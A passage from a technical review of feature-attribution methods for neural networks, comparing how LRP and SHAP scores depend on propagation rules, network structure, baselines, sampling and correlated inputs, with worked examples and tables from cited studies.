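| Noise on the same inputs | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |
| Noise on different inputs | (5.25, −4.75, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 5.25, −4.75) | 0.14 | 10.02 | 1.41 |

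SSM correctly scores the second and third explanations lower, but the fourth scores as well as the first despite being very noisy. The combined score mainly counts how many distinct patterns an explanation contains, and noise that differs between classes counts as distinct patterns. A method can also be target-sensitive without being faithful, since it can produce a different heatmap for each class and be wrong about all of them.

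For LRP, Maeß and colleagues connect noise to $\gamma$, the gamma rule's boost to positive weights. If $c$ is the highest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active neuron in a layer, that layer can increase the total absolute relevance by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

With $c = 0.9$, the limit is 19 when $\gamma$ is 0 and 2.6 when $\gamma$ is 1. The limits multiply across layers, so a small increase in $\gamma$ can remove a lot of noise from a deep network's explanations.

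The experiments used an 11-layer network for MNIST digits and a standard image classifier, VGG16, for ImageNet, with 100 images from each dataset. Maeß and colleagues varied $\gamma$ for LRP and the amount of noise for SmoothGrad, and also tested integrated gradients. They included sampled Shapley values on MNIST only, because of the computing cost. They compared SSM with pixel-flipping, which removed the top 5% of features, and with Shannon entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the relevance. The table gives each method's median score at its best setting:

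| Score | LRP (best $\gamma$) | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: SSM (higher is better) | 1.24 (0.04) | 1.31 | 1.26 | not tested |
| ImageNet: pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 4.81 (0.3) | 4.81 | 5.03 | not tested |
| MNIST: SSM (higher is better) | 1.18 (0.04) | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| MNIST: pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 3.53 (0.07) | 5.10 | 4.58 | 3.49 |
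| MNIST: entropy (lower is better) | 4.61 (0.10) | 5.80 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

Raising $\gamma$ made LRP less noisy but also less able to distinguish classes, and SmoothGrad showed a similar trend as its noise level increased. On both datasets, SSM was highest at an intermediate $\gamma$, which Maeß and colleagues call a "sweet spot". SSM can range from 1 to about 3.2 for ten classes and from 1 to about 31.6 for a thousand, but all the scores were low, which means that a single pattern dominated every method's explanations.

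Researchers introduced entropy as a test for noise, but it turned out to reflect both faithfulness and stability. Noise raises a heatmap's entropy, and so does spreading relevance over too many pixels to distinguish classes. Entropy can also fail to detect noise completely. SmoothGrad got its lowest entropy with the least smoothing, when its heatmaps were visibly unstable, because a few extremely strong pixels made the rest of the noise look negligible.

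Maeß and colleagues report that pixel-flipping also favours a compromise, but on ImageNet the compromise leans towards low noise. The best $\gamma$ there was 0.3 for both pixel-flipping and entropy, and they use this same value to illustrate heatmaps with too little target sensitivity. An analyst who tuned LRP by pixel-flipping alone could therefore end up with clean heatmaps that look much the same for a dog as for a fox.

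## Why LRP's scores depend on its rules and on the network's structure

LRP gives the same attributions each time the same program applies the same rules to a fixed model and input. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) therefore chose it for their study of retrained models, *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, because randomness in the method couldn't cause differences between explanations. But the attributions still depend on the rule chosen for each layer, and even the way a programmer arranges the network's calculations can change them. Both choices affect faithfulness and input stability.

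### What the epsilon rule costs

The epsilon rule steadies LRP where a neuron's total is close to zero. In the worked example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the rule's effect is easy to follow. When the neuron is on, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{z}{z + \varepsilon} \qquad \text{with } z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the fraction is 1 until the neuron switches off, and then both attributions suddenly drop to zero. With any positive $\varepsilon$, the fraction shrinks to zero along with $z$, so the attributions don't jump. The table shows the ratio and infidelity for several values of $\varepsilon$. The ratio is the change in attributions divided by the change in input for the step from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.49, 0.5), and infidelity is computed for deleting one input at a time.

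| $\varepsilon$ | Attributions at (2, 1) | Infidelity at (2, 1) | Ratio across the kink | Infidelity at (0.51, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | about 36 | 0.245 |
| 0.01 | (1.99, 1.00) | below 0.001 | about 18 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | (1.90, 0.95) | 0.006 | about 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 1 | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.28 | about 0.35 | below 0.001 |

A moderate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 makes LRP about eleven times more stable across the kink and improves faithfulness near it, where the neuron is barely on. At (2, 1), where the neuron is clearly on, the attributions no longer match the effects of deleting each input, which are 2 and 1, but the error is only 5%.

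The best $\varepsilon$ for a whole network is hard to choose because it is a fixed amount, while neurons' totals differ in scale. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 removes 0.1% of the relevance from a neuron with a total of 100, but two-thirds from one with a total of 0.05.

### The order of multiplication

LRP's basic rules cover weighted sums, in which LRP can treat the weights as fixed. Transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of LRP that gives each of the two factors half of the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this version's attributions can depend on the order of multiplication.

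Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first and then multiplies their product by $x_3$, LRP gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product, which it splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
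| LRP for $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP for $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley values don't depend on how the inputs are grouped because they are calculated only from the outputs. The product is zero until all three inputs are present, so whichever input is added last contributes the full 24. Each input is last in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 8. Averaging LRP's scores over all three ways of grouping the inputs also gives 8 for each.

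Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so a faithful ranking would rate the three inputs equally. Both LRP results rank one input above the others only because the network multiplied by it last. The gap grows with the number of inputs multiplied. If a network multiplies ten inputs one after another, the last gets half the relevance and the first gets 1/512.

A method has "implementation invariance" if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. To test this on real data, You et al. built two small attention networks for handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical results.

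Integrated gradients was invariant but not faithful. Its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of deleting single pixels, compared with about 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two networks. In ordinary transformers, a softmax between the two multiplications prevents this kind of reordering, but the test networks had none. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is sensitive to structure, but not how much this matters in ordinary transformers.

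### Relevance and the softmax

An attention layer first computes a score for how much each word should draw on every other word. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer then uses them to average the words' "value" vectors. LRP can handle this step in two ways. Constant-attention LRP, which *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the weights and sends it back through the softmax. If $z_i$ is a score, $a_i$ is the resulting weight and $R_{a_i}$ is that weight's relevance, the score receives

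$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Bigl( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k} \Bigr)$$

The relevances this rule assigns can change even when the softmax weights do not. For example, two words with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule assigns the scores relevances of 0.24 and 0. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, but the relevances become 1.43 and −1.19.

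In both cases the total is 0.24 instead of 1. You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance, but Arras et al. point out that the softmax rule does not, and the calculation supports them. Arras et al. justify the loss by comparing it to the relevance that a bias absorbs, since a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

You et al. suspect that the softmax rule also reduces faithfulness because it relies on a straight-line approximation, which describes small changes in the scores, whereas deleting a word is a large change. If several words have high and similar scores, the approximated effect may be small even though removing one of them would change the output considerably.

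They tested both versions of LRP on BERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains short texts, and IMDB, which contains long ones. One score is the correlation between the attributions and the effects of deleting single words. The other is the gap between two deletion curves, one for removing the lowest-ranked words first and one for removing the highest-ranked first. A larger gap is better.

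| Dataset | Method | Correlation with single deletions | Gap between deletion curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | Constant-attention LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Single-deletion effects themselves | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | Constant-attention LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Single-deletion effects themselves | 1 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. also switched rules in one layer at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers of the twelve-layer network.

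This is moderate evidence against the softmax rule. Constant-attention LRP skips both the softmax and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Single-deletion effects are also a questionable standard, and a low correlation with them may partly reflect their own weakness. On IMDB, a ranking based on these effects had less than half the gap of either LRP version, probably because long reviews contain many words that can stand in for each other.

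### Evidence for LRP on transformers

In other tests, Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the methods they compared it with, including constant-attention LRP. They evaluated it on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

Arras and colleagues compared both versions with ALTI-Logit, which also divides a prediction into contributions. ALTI-Logit treats attention weights as constants too, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward blocks that follow each attention layer. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are*". Grammatically, this choice should depend on the verb's subject. The dataset had about 29,000 examples from real text, and the evaluation used only those that the model got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two words or word pieces with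 the highest attributions.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | Constant-attention LRP | AttnLRP | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | not tested | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | not tested | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

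AttnLRP did best on Llama and beat constant-attention LRP on BERT, while ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2. The three methods ranked in the same order on the small and large versions of GPT-2, so size doesn't explain these differences. Arras and colleagues could not explain the pattern, since the models' components are mostly similar.

The two studies, which used different tasks and tests, got conflicting results for BERT. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb, and constant-attention LRP was better at predicting the effect of deleting a word from a short review. Finding the subject is partly a test of plausibility, because a model can choose the right verb form using other clues in the sentence. But it is a stronger test than most comparisons with human annotations, because a model can hardly get difficult sentences right without using the subject.

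Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject had a positive attribution and all other words had zero or negative ones. Both LRP versions scored between 0.23 and 0.45, while random attributions scored 0.50. They conclude that the check is unsuitable, which is reasonable because other words can also support the right verb form. But for the same reason, a positive LRP attribution does little to identify the word that decides the answer.

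Each new type of network needs new LRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses this problem with DynamicLRP, a program that assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of to whole layers. With 47 rules, it covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 networks, including ones that process speech and images.

They measured faithfulness by the gap between deletion curves. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and the existing AttnLRP program both scored 1.46, compared with −0.02 for random attributions. On the older image network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an established LRP program scored 1.69 and SmoothGrad scored 1.50. The difference between the two LRP programs on VGG16 is over 40% as large as the difference between the established one and SmoothGrad, and a benchmark that reports a single score for "LRP" doesn't show this variation.

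Having a rule for every operation doesn't establish which rule is right for each one. *Revisiting LRP* criticises earlier transformer versions of LRP for ignoring positional encoding, the part of the input that tells the model where each word is. If a model relies on a word because the word comes first, those versions lose the relevance that belongs to its position. According to *HiLRP* (2026), AttnLRP has no rule for the step in which some vision transformers merge neighbouring image patches.

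### Canonization and the search for rules

The problem of equivalent networks getting different attributions is older than transformers. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's value. After training, this is a fixed multiplication and addition, so a programmer can merge it into a neighbouring layer, a step called canonization, without changing any output.

The worked example can be written as a layer that adds the inputs to get 3, followed by a normalization layer that subtracts 1. If an LRP program has no rule for normalization and passes the relevance of 2 straight through, the inputs get (1.33, 0.67). Merging the layers turns the −1 into an ordinary bias, and the basic rule then gives (2, 1). The merged network's scores match the effect of deleting each input alone, while the unmerged network's scores sum to the effect of deleting both. Merging makes LRP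 treat the two networks consistently, but it doesn't necessarily make the attributions more faithful.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues measured the effect on four image networks, using two common sets of LRP rules. One combines the epsilon rule with a rule that uses only positive contributions, and the other is the alpha-beta rule with positive contributions doubled. They measured faithfulness as the average fall in output as they blurred the top-ranked regions. They measured sensitivity as the average change in attributions after a slight change to the input, so lower sensitivity is better.

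| Network | Epsilon and positive: faithfulness | Epsilon and positive: sensitivity | Alpha-beta: faithfulness | Alpha-beta: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

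Canonization improved both faithfulness and input stability for DenseNet under both sets of rules. For the other three networks, input stability got slightly or considerably worse, and faithfulness changed little, except for a large fall for EfficientNet under the alpha-beta rule. Pahde and colleagues conclude that canonization is generally beneficial, which is fair for their full set of measures but not for input stability.

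They also searched for the best rules for the VGG-13 network by dividing its layers into four groups and trying six values of $\gamma$, the gamma rule's boost to positive weights, in each group. Testing each setting with and without canonization gave 2,592 combinations. Input stability depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the earliest layers, while the difference between explanations for different classes depended mostly on $\gamma$ in the final layers. Strong boosts in the earliest layers gave cleaner heatmaps and better faithfulness, but the best combination was different for each score.

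Such a search is useful but risks overfitting. The best of 2,592 settings will score well partly by chance, so it should be scored on images not used in the search. A faithfulness score used to choose the rules is also weaker evidence than the same score for rules fixed in advance.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Another way to stabilise LRP is to average its scores over many slightly altered copies of an input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. The averages then differ between runs unless the analyst reuses the same random numbers to alter the input. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how quickly such averages converge.

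They use a standard result about averages, Hoeffding's inequality. If an attribution always lies within a range of width $w$, the number of copies needed to bring its average within $t$ of the true mean, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is

$$m = \frac{w^2}{2t^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

For the alpha-beta rule, the proven limits on $w$ don't depend on the size of the network's weights, but the limit for the gradient does. If the rule uses only positive contributions and the output starts with a relevance of 1, every attribution lies between 0 and 1, so $w = 1$. It then takes 185 copies to get an average within 0.1 of its true mean with 95% probability.

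That guarantee is of little practical use for images. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the average pixel's share of the relevance is about 0.00002, so an error of 0.1 would be about 5,000 times as large. The limit is even looser when the rule doubles positive contributions and subtracts negative ones: $3 \times 4^{n-1}$ for a network of $n$ layers, or nearly 800,000 for ten layers.

Binder and colleagues took 1,000 images and three networks, averaged the attributions over two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each image, and measured the distance between the two averages. The distances were often hundreds or thousands of times larger for the squared gradient than for LRP, but much of this difference comes from the attributions having different units. After rescaling, the gradient's distances were 2.1 to 5.1 times those of LRP's positive-only rule, and 0.9 to 2.2 times those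 of the rule that also subtracts negative contributions. So LRP's averages usually settle faster, by a modest factor that depends on the rule.

Faster settling makes LRP's attributions more repeatable, but these experiments did not measure whether it makes them more faithful. It may even accompany lower faithfulness, because an explanation that hardly reacts to the model will settle quickly, just as a constant explanation would. Binder and colleagues say that the insensitivity to weight size explains why, in earlier tests, LRP attributions changed little when researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones.

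### Retrained text classifiers

No choice of rule can make LRP give the same explanation for models that work differently. Bogaert and colleagues measured how much the explanations vary by training a French language model, CamemBERT, 100 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. All 100 versions used the same 8,000 texts, and the random seed changed only their order. They then used LRP to explain each version's predictions for ten short excerpts.

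All 100 models gave the same label to eight of the ten excerpts, and 96 agreed on a ninth. The tenth was from an opinion piece, and 57 models labelled it news while 43 did not. The words with the highest attributions were almost entirely different between these two groups, as one would expect, since the explanations were for opposite predictions.

Bogaert and colleagues compared explanations of the same prediction by correlating each one with the average of all the others, then averaging these correlations. With all words included, the result was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news excerpts and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion excerpts. These numbers overstate the agreement between models, because averaging the other explanations removes much of the variation between them. If every pair of explanations is equally similar, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models'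 explanations, and a score of 0.45 to about 0.2.

Agreement was even lower for the top word of each explanation alone. Bogaert and colleagues also asked 42 people to classify the excerpts and highlight the words that led to their choice. These people agreed on the most important word more than the models did. An explanation that uses LRP to report only a main reason therefore reports the part most likely to change after retraining.

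Rounding the attributions into four levels of importance increased agreement on the top words without changing the models or their predictions. Bogaert and colleagues warn that part of such gains may come from the ties that rounding creates.

LRP is deterministic, so the variation can't come from sampling noise, but it doesn't necessarily come from differences in how the models reason. A small difference in weights can also push a neuron across a kink in its activation function and change the attributions much more than the output. Bogaert and colleagues assumed that LRP was faithful enough and did not test it on these models. They also used a 2021 version of LRP that Arras and colleagues left out of their comparison, because it doesn't conserve relevance layer by layer within attention and because Achtibat and colleagues had found it numerically unstable. A deletion test on each of the 100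 models would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the rules.

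## Why SHAP's scores depend on baselines, sampling and correlated inputs

Unlike LRP attributions, exact Shapley values depend only on the function that a network computes, the input and the baseline. Changing the baseline changes what SHAP computes, and estimating the values adds error.

### Exact values and estimates

For the worked example $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, a baseline of (0, 0) gives Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5) at the input (2, 1). A baseline of (1, 1) gives (1, 0), because the second input equals its baseline value, so replacing it changes nothing. Both results are exact, so more computing time will not reduce the difference between them.

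KernelSHAP can add error by sampling both the subsets of features it evaluates (coalitions) and the training data it uses to fill in absent features (the background).

SHAP's scores vary between runs if the intended baseline is the whole training set but each run draws a new sample of 100 cases from it. Suppose the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average output over 100 random cases then has a standard error of 3 points, so the averages in two runs typically differ by about 4 points. The attributions for a prediction add up to its difference from this average, so their total shifts by the same amount. Reusing the same 100 cases makes the runs agree but doesn't bring them closer to the values for the whole training set. If the analyst instead defines the baseline as those 100 cases, they add no error.

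### Completing layers of coalitions

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) traced KernelSHAP's poor repeatability to the way it samples coalitions. They group coalitions into layers, where Layer 1 contains those with only one feature present or only one absent, Layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers have 30, 210 and 910 coalitions.

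With a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP completes the first two layers and draws the other 960 coalitions at random from all the remaining layers. The modified method, ST-SHAP, also completes the third layer and draws only the last 50 at random, all from the fourth. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP uses only complete layers and draws no coalitions at random.

In one example, Kelodjou and colleagues used KernelSHAP to explain the same prediction 20 times, listing four features each time, and the overlap between the lists was 0.74. With complete layers, the lists from ST-SHAP had an overlap of 1.0 on every dataset shown.

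Complete layers guarantee repeatability but not accuracy, and neither does a correct sum. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to sum to the output minus the starting point, however few coalitions it evaluates. With Layer 1 alone, Kelodjou and colleagues show that the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = a_j + \frac{1}{n} \Bigl( v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_i a_i \Bigr)$$

Here $a_j$ is the average of two changes in output, one from adding feature $j$ to an empty coalition and one from adding it after all the other features. The second term divides whatever these averages do not account for equally among all $n$ features.

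Suppose a model adds 12 points to an applicant's risk score if at least two of three warning signs are present, and ignores a fourth feature. An applicant has all three signs. No sign has any effect on its own, and removing any one leaves two, so every $a_j$ is zero. The formula therefore gives each feature an equal share of the 12 points:

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Unused feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
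| Layer 1 only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The Layer 1 attributions are perfectly repeatable and have the right sum, but they credit a feature the model never uses. In this case, completing Layer 2 would correct the error because it would cover every coalition.

On real data, Layer 1 was often a good approximation. For models of Boston house prices, it explained 98–99% of the variation in the exact values. For a random forest predicting credit-card defaults, it explained only 2% on average, hardly better than giving every feature the same attribution, though that comparison used just ten cases. Kelodjou and colleagues also report that ST-SHAP is as faithful as KernelSHAP, but their main measure is how well each method's linear model fits the coalitions used to build it, which is little evidence of how well it fits the ones left out.

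### Explanation multiplicity

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* defines explanation multiplicity as the existence of substantially different explanations of the same decision. Each run in the study uses two random seeds to help identify the source of the differences. One controls model training, and the other controls KernelSHAP, mainly by drawing a new background sample. Varying one seed at a time separates stability under retraining from the repeatability of KernelSHAP on a fixed model.

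The study covers six types of model and three datasets: 45,960 income records with 8 features, 988 German credit records with 16, and 392 diabetes records with 8. Most of the variation came from retraining on the two small datasets and from KernelSHAP on the income data.

The study attributes the income result to a background sample that is too coarse for "high-dimensional" data, which is doubtful because the income data has no more features than the diabetes data. A likelier reason is that models trained on so many records hardly differ, which leaves KernelSHAP as the main remaining source of variation. Eight features have only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, well within KernelSHAP's usual budget of about 2,000. If the study used a budget of that size, the variation came from redrawing the background, and completing layers would not reduce it. Keeping the background fixed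 would reduce it, as would using a larger one than the study's 100 cases (50 for diabetes).

How serious the variation looks depends on the score. Suppose two runs give these attributions:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| D | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| E | 0.028 | 0.031 |

The distance between the two lists is 0.0045, about 2% of the length of either list, so the explanation would count as stable under a magnitude-based score. But the top three features are A, B and C in the first run and A, E and D in the second, an overlap of 0.2. If an applicant were given three reasons, two of them would differ between the runs.

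In the German credit data, one feature dominated, followed by several nearly equal ones. In the income data, the top features themselves varied considerably. Across all datasets and models, changes in the top three features were often close to a random reference level, while distances looked much smaller by comparison.

"Random" is misleading here, though, because the reference for rankings only moderately shuffles a shared order. At its central setting, each pair of neighbouring features changes places about 29% of the time. The study chose that setting to match the variation it had observed, so the close match with the results is not surprising. The reference for distances redistributes the attributions much more freely, which makes the observed distances look small. The top features do change, but these comparisons don't show that their order is close to random.

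For confident predictions (probabilities above 90% or below 10%), the attributions varied less in absolute terms than for uncertain ones, but they were also smaller, so a little noise could still change their ranking.

### Stable trees and unstable networks

A study of fraud detection appears to show a large advantage for TreeSHAP. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used a dataset of 590,540 online transactions. For each model, they ranked the features by SHAP importance in 30 random subsamples of 200 test transactions and calculated Kendall's $W$:

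| Model | SHAP method | Kendall's $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | TreeSHAP | 0.991 |
| LSTM (a network that processes sequences) | DeepSHAP | 0.496 |
| Transformer | GradientSHAP | 0.509 |
| Graph network (links related transactions) | KernelSHAP | 1.000 |

Each ranking comes from different transactions, so the scores don't measure repeatability. If a network relies on different features for different transactions, its global ranking should vary between subsamples even when every attribution is exact. A $W$ of 0.50 is also far above the average of about 0.03 expected from 30 random rankings.

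Uddin and Aziz suggest that TreeSHAP scored high because its computation is exact, but the models differ as well as the SHAP methods. Boosted trees may never use many of the 431 features, and those features get zero in every subsample, so their order doesn't change. A neural network usually gives even minor features a small effect, so their order can vary. The graph network is also a counterexample, because it scored 1.000 with KernelSHAP, which only estimates SHAP values. However, that ranking covered 64 internal values of the network instead of the original features, so the score isn't comparable with the others.

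Separating the effect of the SHAP method from that of the model would require using the same method on every model, or several methods on one model. Uddin and Aziz made one comparison of the second kind, using DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP on the LSTM. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.49, so the methods aren't interchangeable, but the correlation doesn't show which is more stable or faithful.

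The study also calls the LSTM's attributions unfaithful, partly because the model's AUC was 0.49, no better than chance (0.5), when only the top five features were kept. But XGBoost scored 0.50 on the same test. Removing the top five features reduced the LSTM's AUC by 0.55 and XGBoost's by only 0.19. A larger drop usually counts as better comprehensiveness, so this result favours the LSTM's attributions.

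### Eight ways to represent absent features

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces an absent feature. The comparison uses five datasets, including real card payments, and two types of model. The deletion and insertion scores track the model's uncertainty, which should rise quickly as important features are removed and fall quickly as they are restored. The sensitivity score is the change in attributions divided by the change in the model's output after a slight change to the input. The table gives average deletion and insertion scores, and each definition's average sensitivity rank among the eight.

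| Variant | Replacement for absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Sensitivity rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 4.10 |
| Mean baseline | Each feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 5.21 |
| Uniform | Random values within a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 2.81 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a real case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.66 |
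| Joint-marginal | A separate random draw for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.51 |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar on the present features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 4.73 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a target prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.21 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

The filtered conditional variant scored best on insertion and worst on input stability. The zero baseline scored best on deletion, but deletion scores varied so much between datasets and models that its lead is weak evidence. Part of that lead would also come from the test's design if the test replaced deleted features with zeros.

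Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values in a single step so that they could compare the variants at equal speed. They conclude that the differences come from the definitions, not from approximation error. This is reasonable for the zero baseline and filtered conditional variants, where the network found the correct top feature 90% of the time. But it did so only 63% of the time for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual variant, so approximation error could explain part of those results.

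### Correlated inputs

The marginal and conditional variants differ most when inputs are collinear. Suppose a model's output equals the applicant's income score, and in the data the home value score always equals the income score. The average score is 0 and the applicant's is 10.

| | Income | Home value |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 5 | 5 |

The marginal calculation replaces one feature's value while keeping the other's fixed, so home value, which the model never uses, gets no credit. In the conditional calculation, income can be inferred from home value alone, so the two features share the credit.

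The marginal values more faithfully show which inputs the model uses. But they rely on the model's output for impossible applicants, such as one with a high income and an average home value. The conditional values avoid such applicants by mixing the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. Anyone running a deletion test has to make the same choice. If the test replaces features independently, deleting income lowers the output by 10 and deleting home value changes nothing, which matches the marginal values. If it infers a missing feature from the other one, deleting either alone changes nothing, and deleting both lowers the output by 10.

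### How analysts responded to the variants

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested the variants on 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews in total. In each review, participants saw the model's score and, except in control cases, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

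No variant reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the uncertainty was large enough to hide a moderate benefit or harm. But the odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with conditional explanations, 55% with counterfactual ones and 49% with the mean baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, meaning excessive trust in a machine's output. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is concerning, but it doesn't show that the explanations led people to follow the model when it was wrong.

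Participants found the variants with the best faithfulness scores the least clear. They gave the lowest clarity rating to the zero baseline, which scored best on deletion, and the second lowest to the filtered conditional variant, which scored best on insertion. They rated the joint-marginal variant the clearest. Clarity is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so these ratings don't contradict the deletion and insertion scores. However, a lender can't assume that a variant with good faithfulness scores will be easy to understand.

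### Tests that share SHAP's replacement values

A deletion test can favour a method that uses the same replacement values. In the worked example, the zero baseline gives Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5) and the baseline (1, 1) gives (1, 0). The table shows the average squared error when a test deletes one input at a time:

| Shapley values | Test replaces inputs with 0 | Test replaces inputs with 1 |
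|---|---|---|
| Computed with baseline (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Computed with baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each set of values wins when the test uses its own baseline.

This problem may affect *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026), which tests explanations of models that detect attacks on computer networks. Its faithfulness test replaces top-ranked features with baseline averages and correlates the fall in the correct class's score with the size of the attributions. For a neural network, the average correlations over four datasets were 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. SHAP used background data as its baseline, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used zeros.

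For a linear model, this setup favours SHAP. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 5 and an average of 4. Replacing it with its average lowers the output by 2, which is exactly its SHAP value if the background has the same average. Integrated gradients gives 10 with a zero baseline but would also give 2 with the average as its baseline, so SHAP's advantage comes from the baseline rather than the method.

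The evidence is less clear for neural networks. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also ran a version in which SHAP used only harmless traffic as its background, and the other two methods used a training record near the decision threshold. SHAP still led with 0.62, but DeepLIFT rose to 0.54 and integrated gradients fell to 0.43, so second place depended on the baseline. Neither version gave integrated gradients or DeepLIFT the averages that the test used, so the study can't show whether SHAP would keep its lead if every method had the same baseline.

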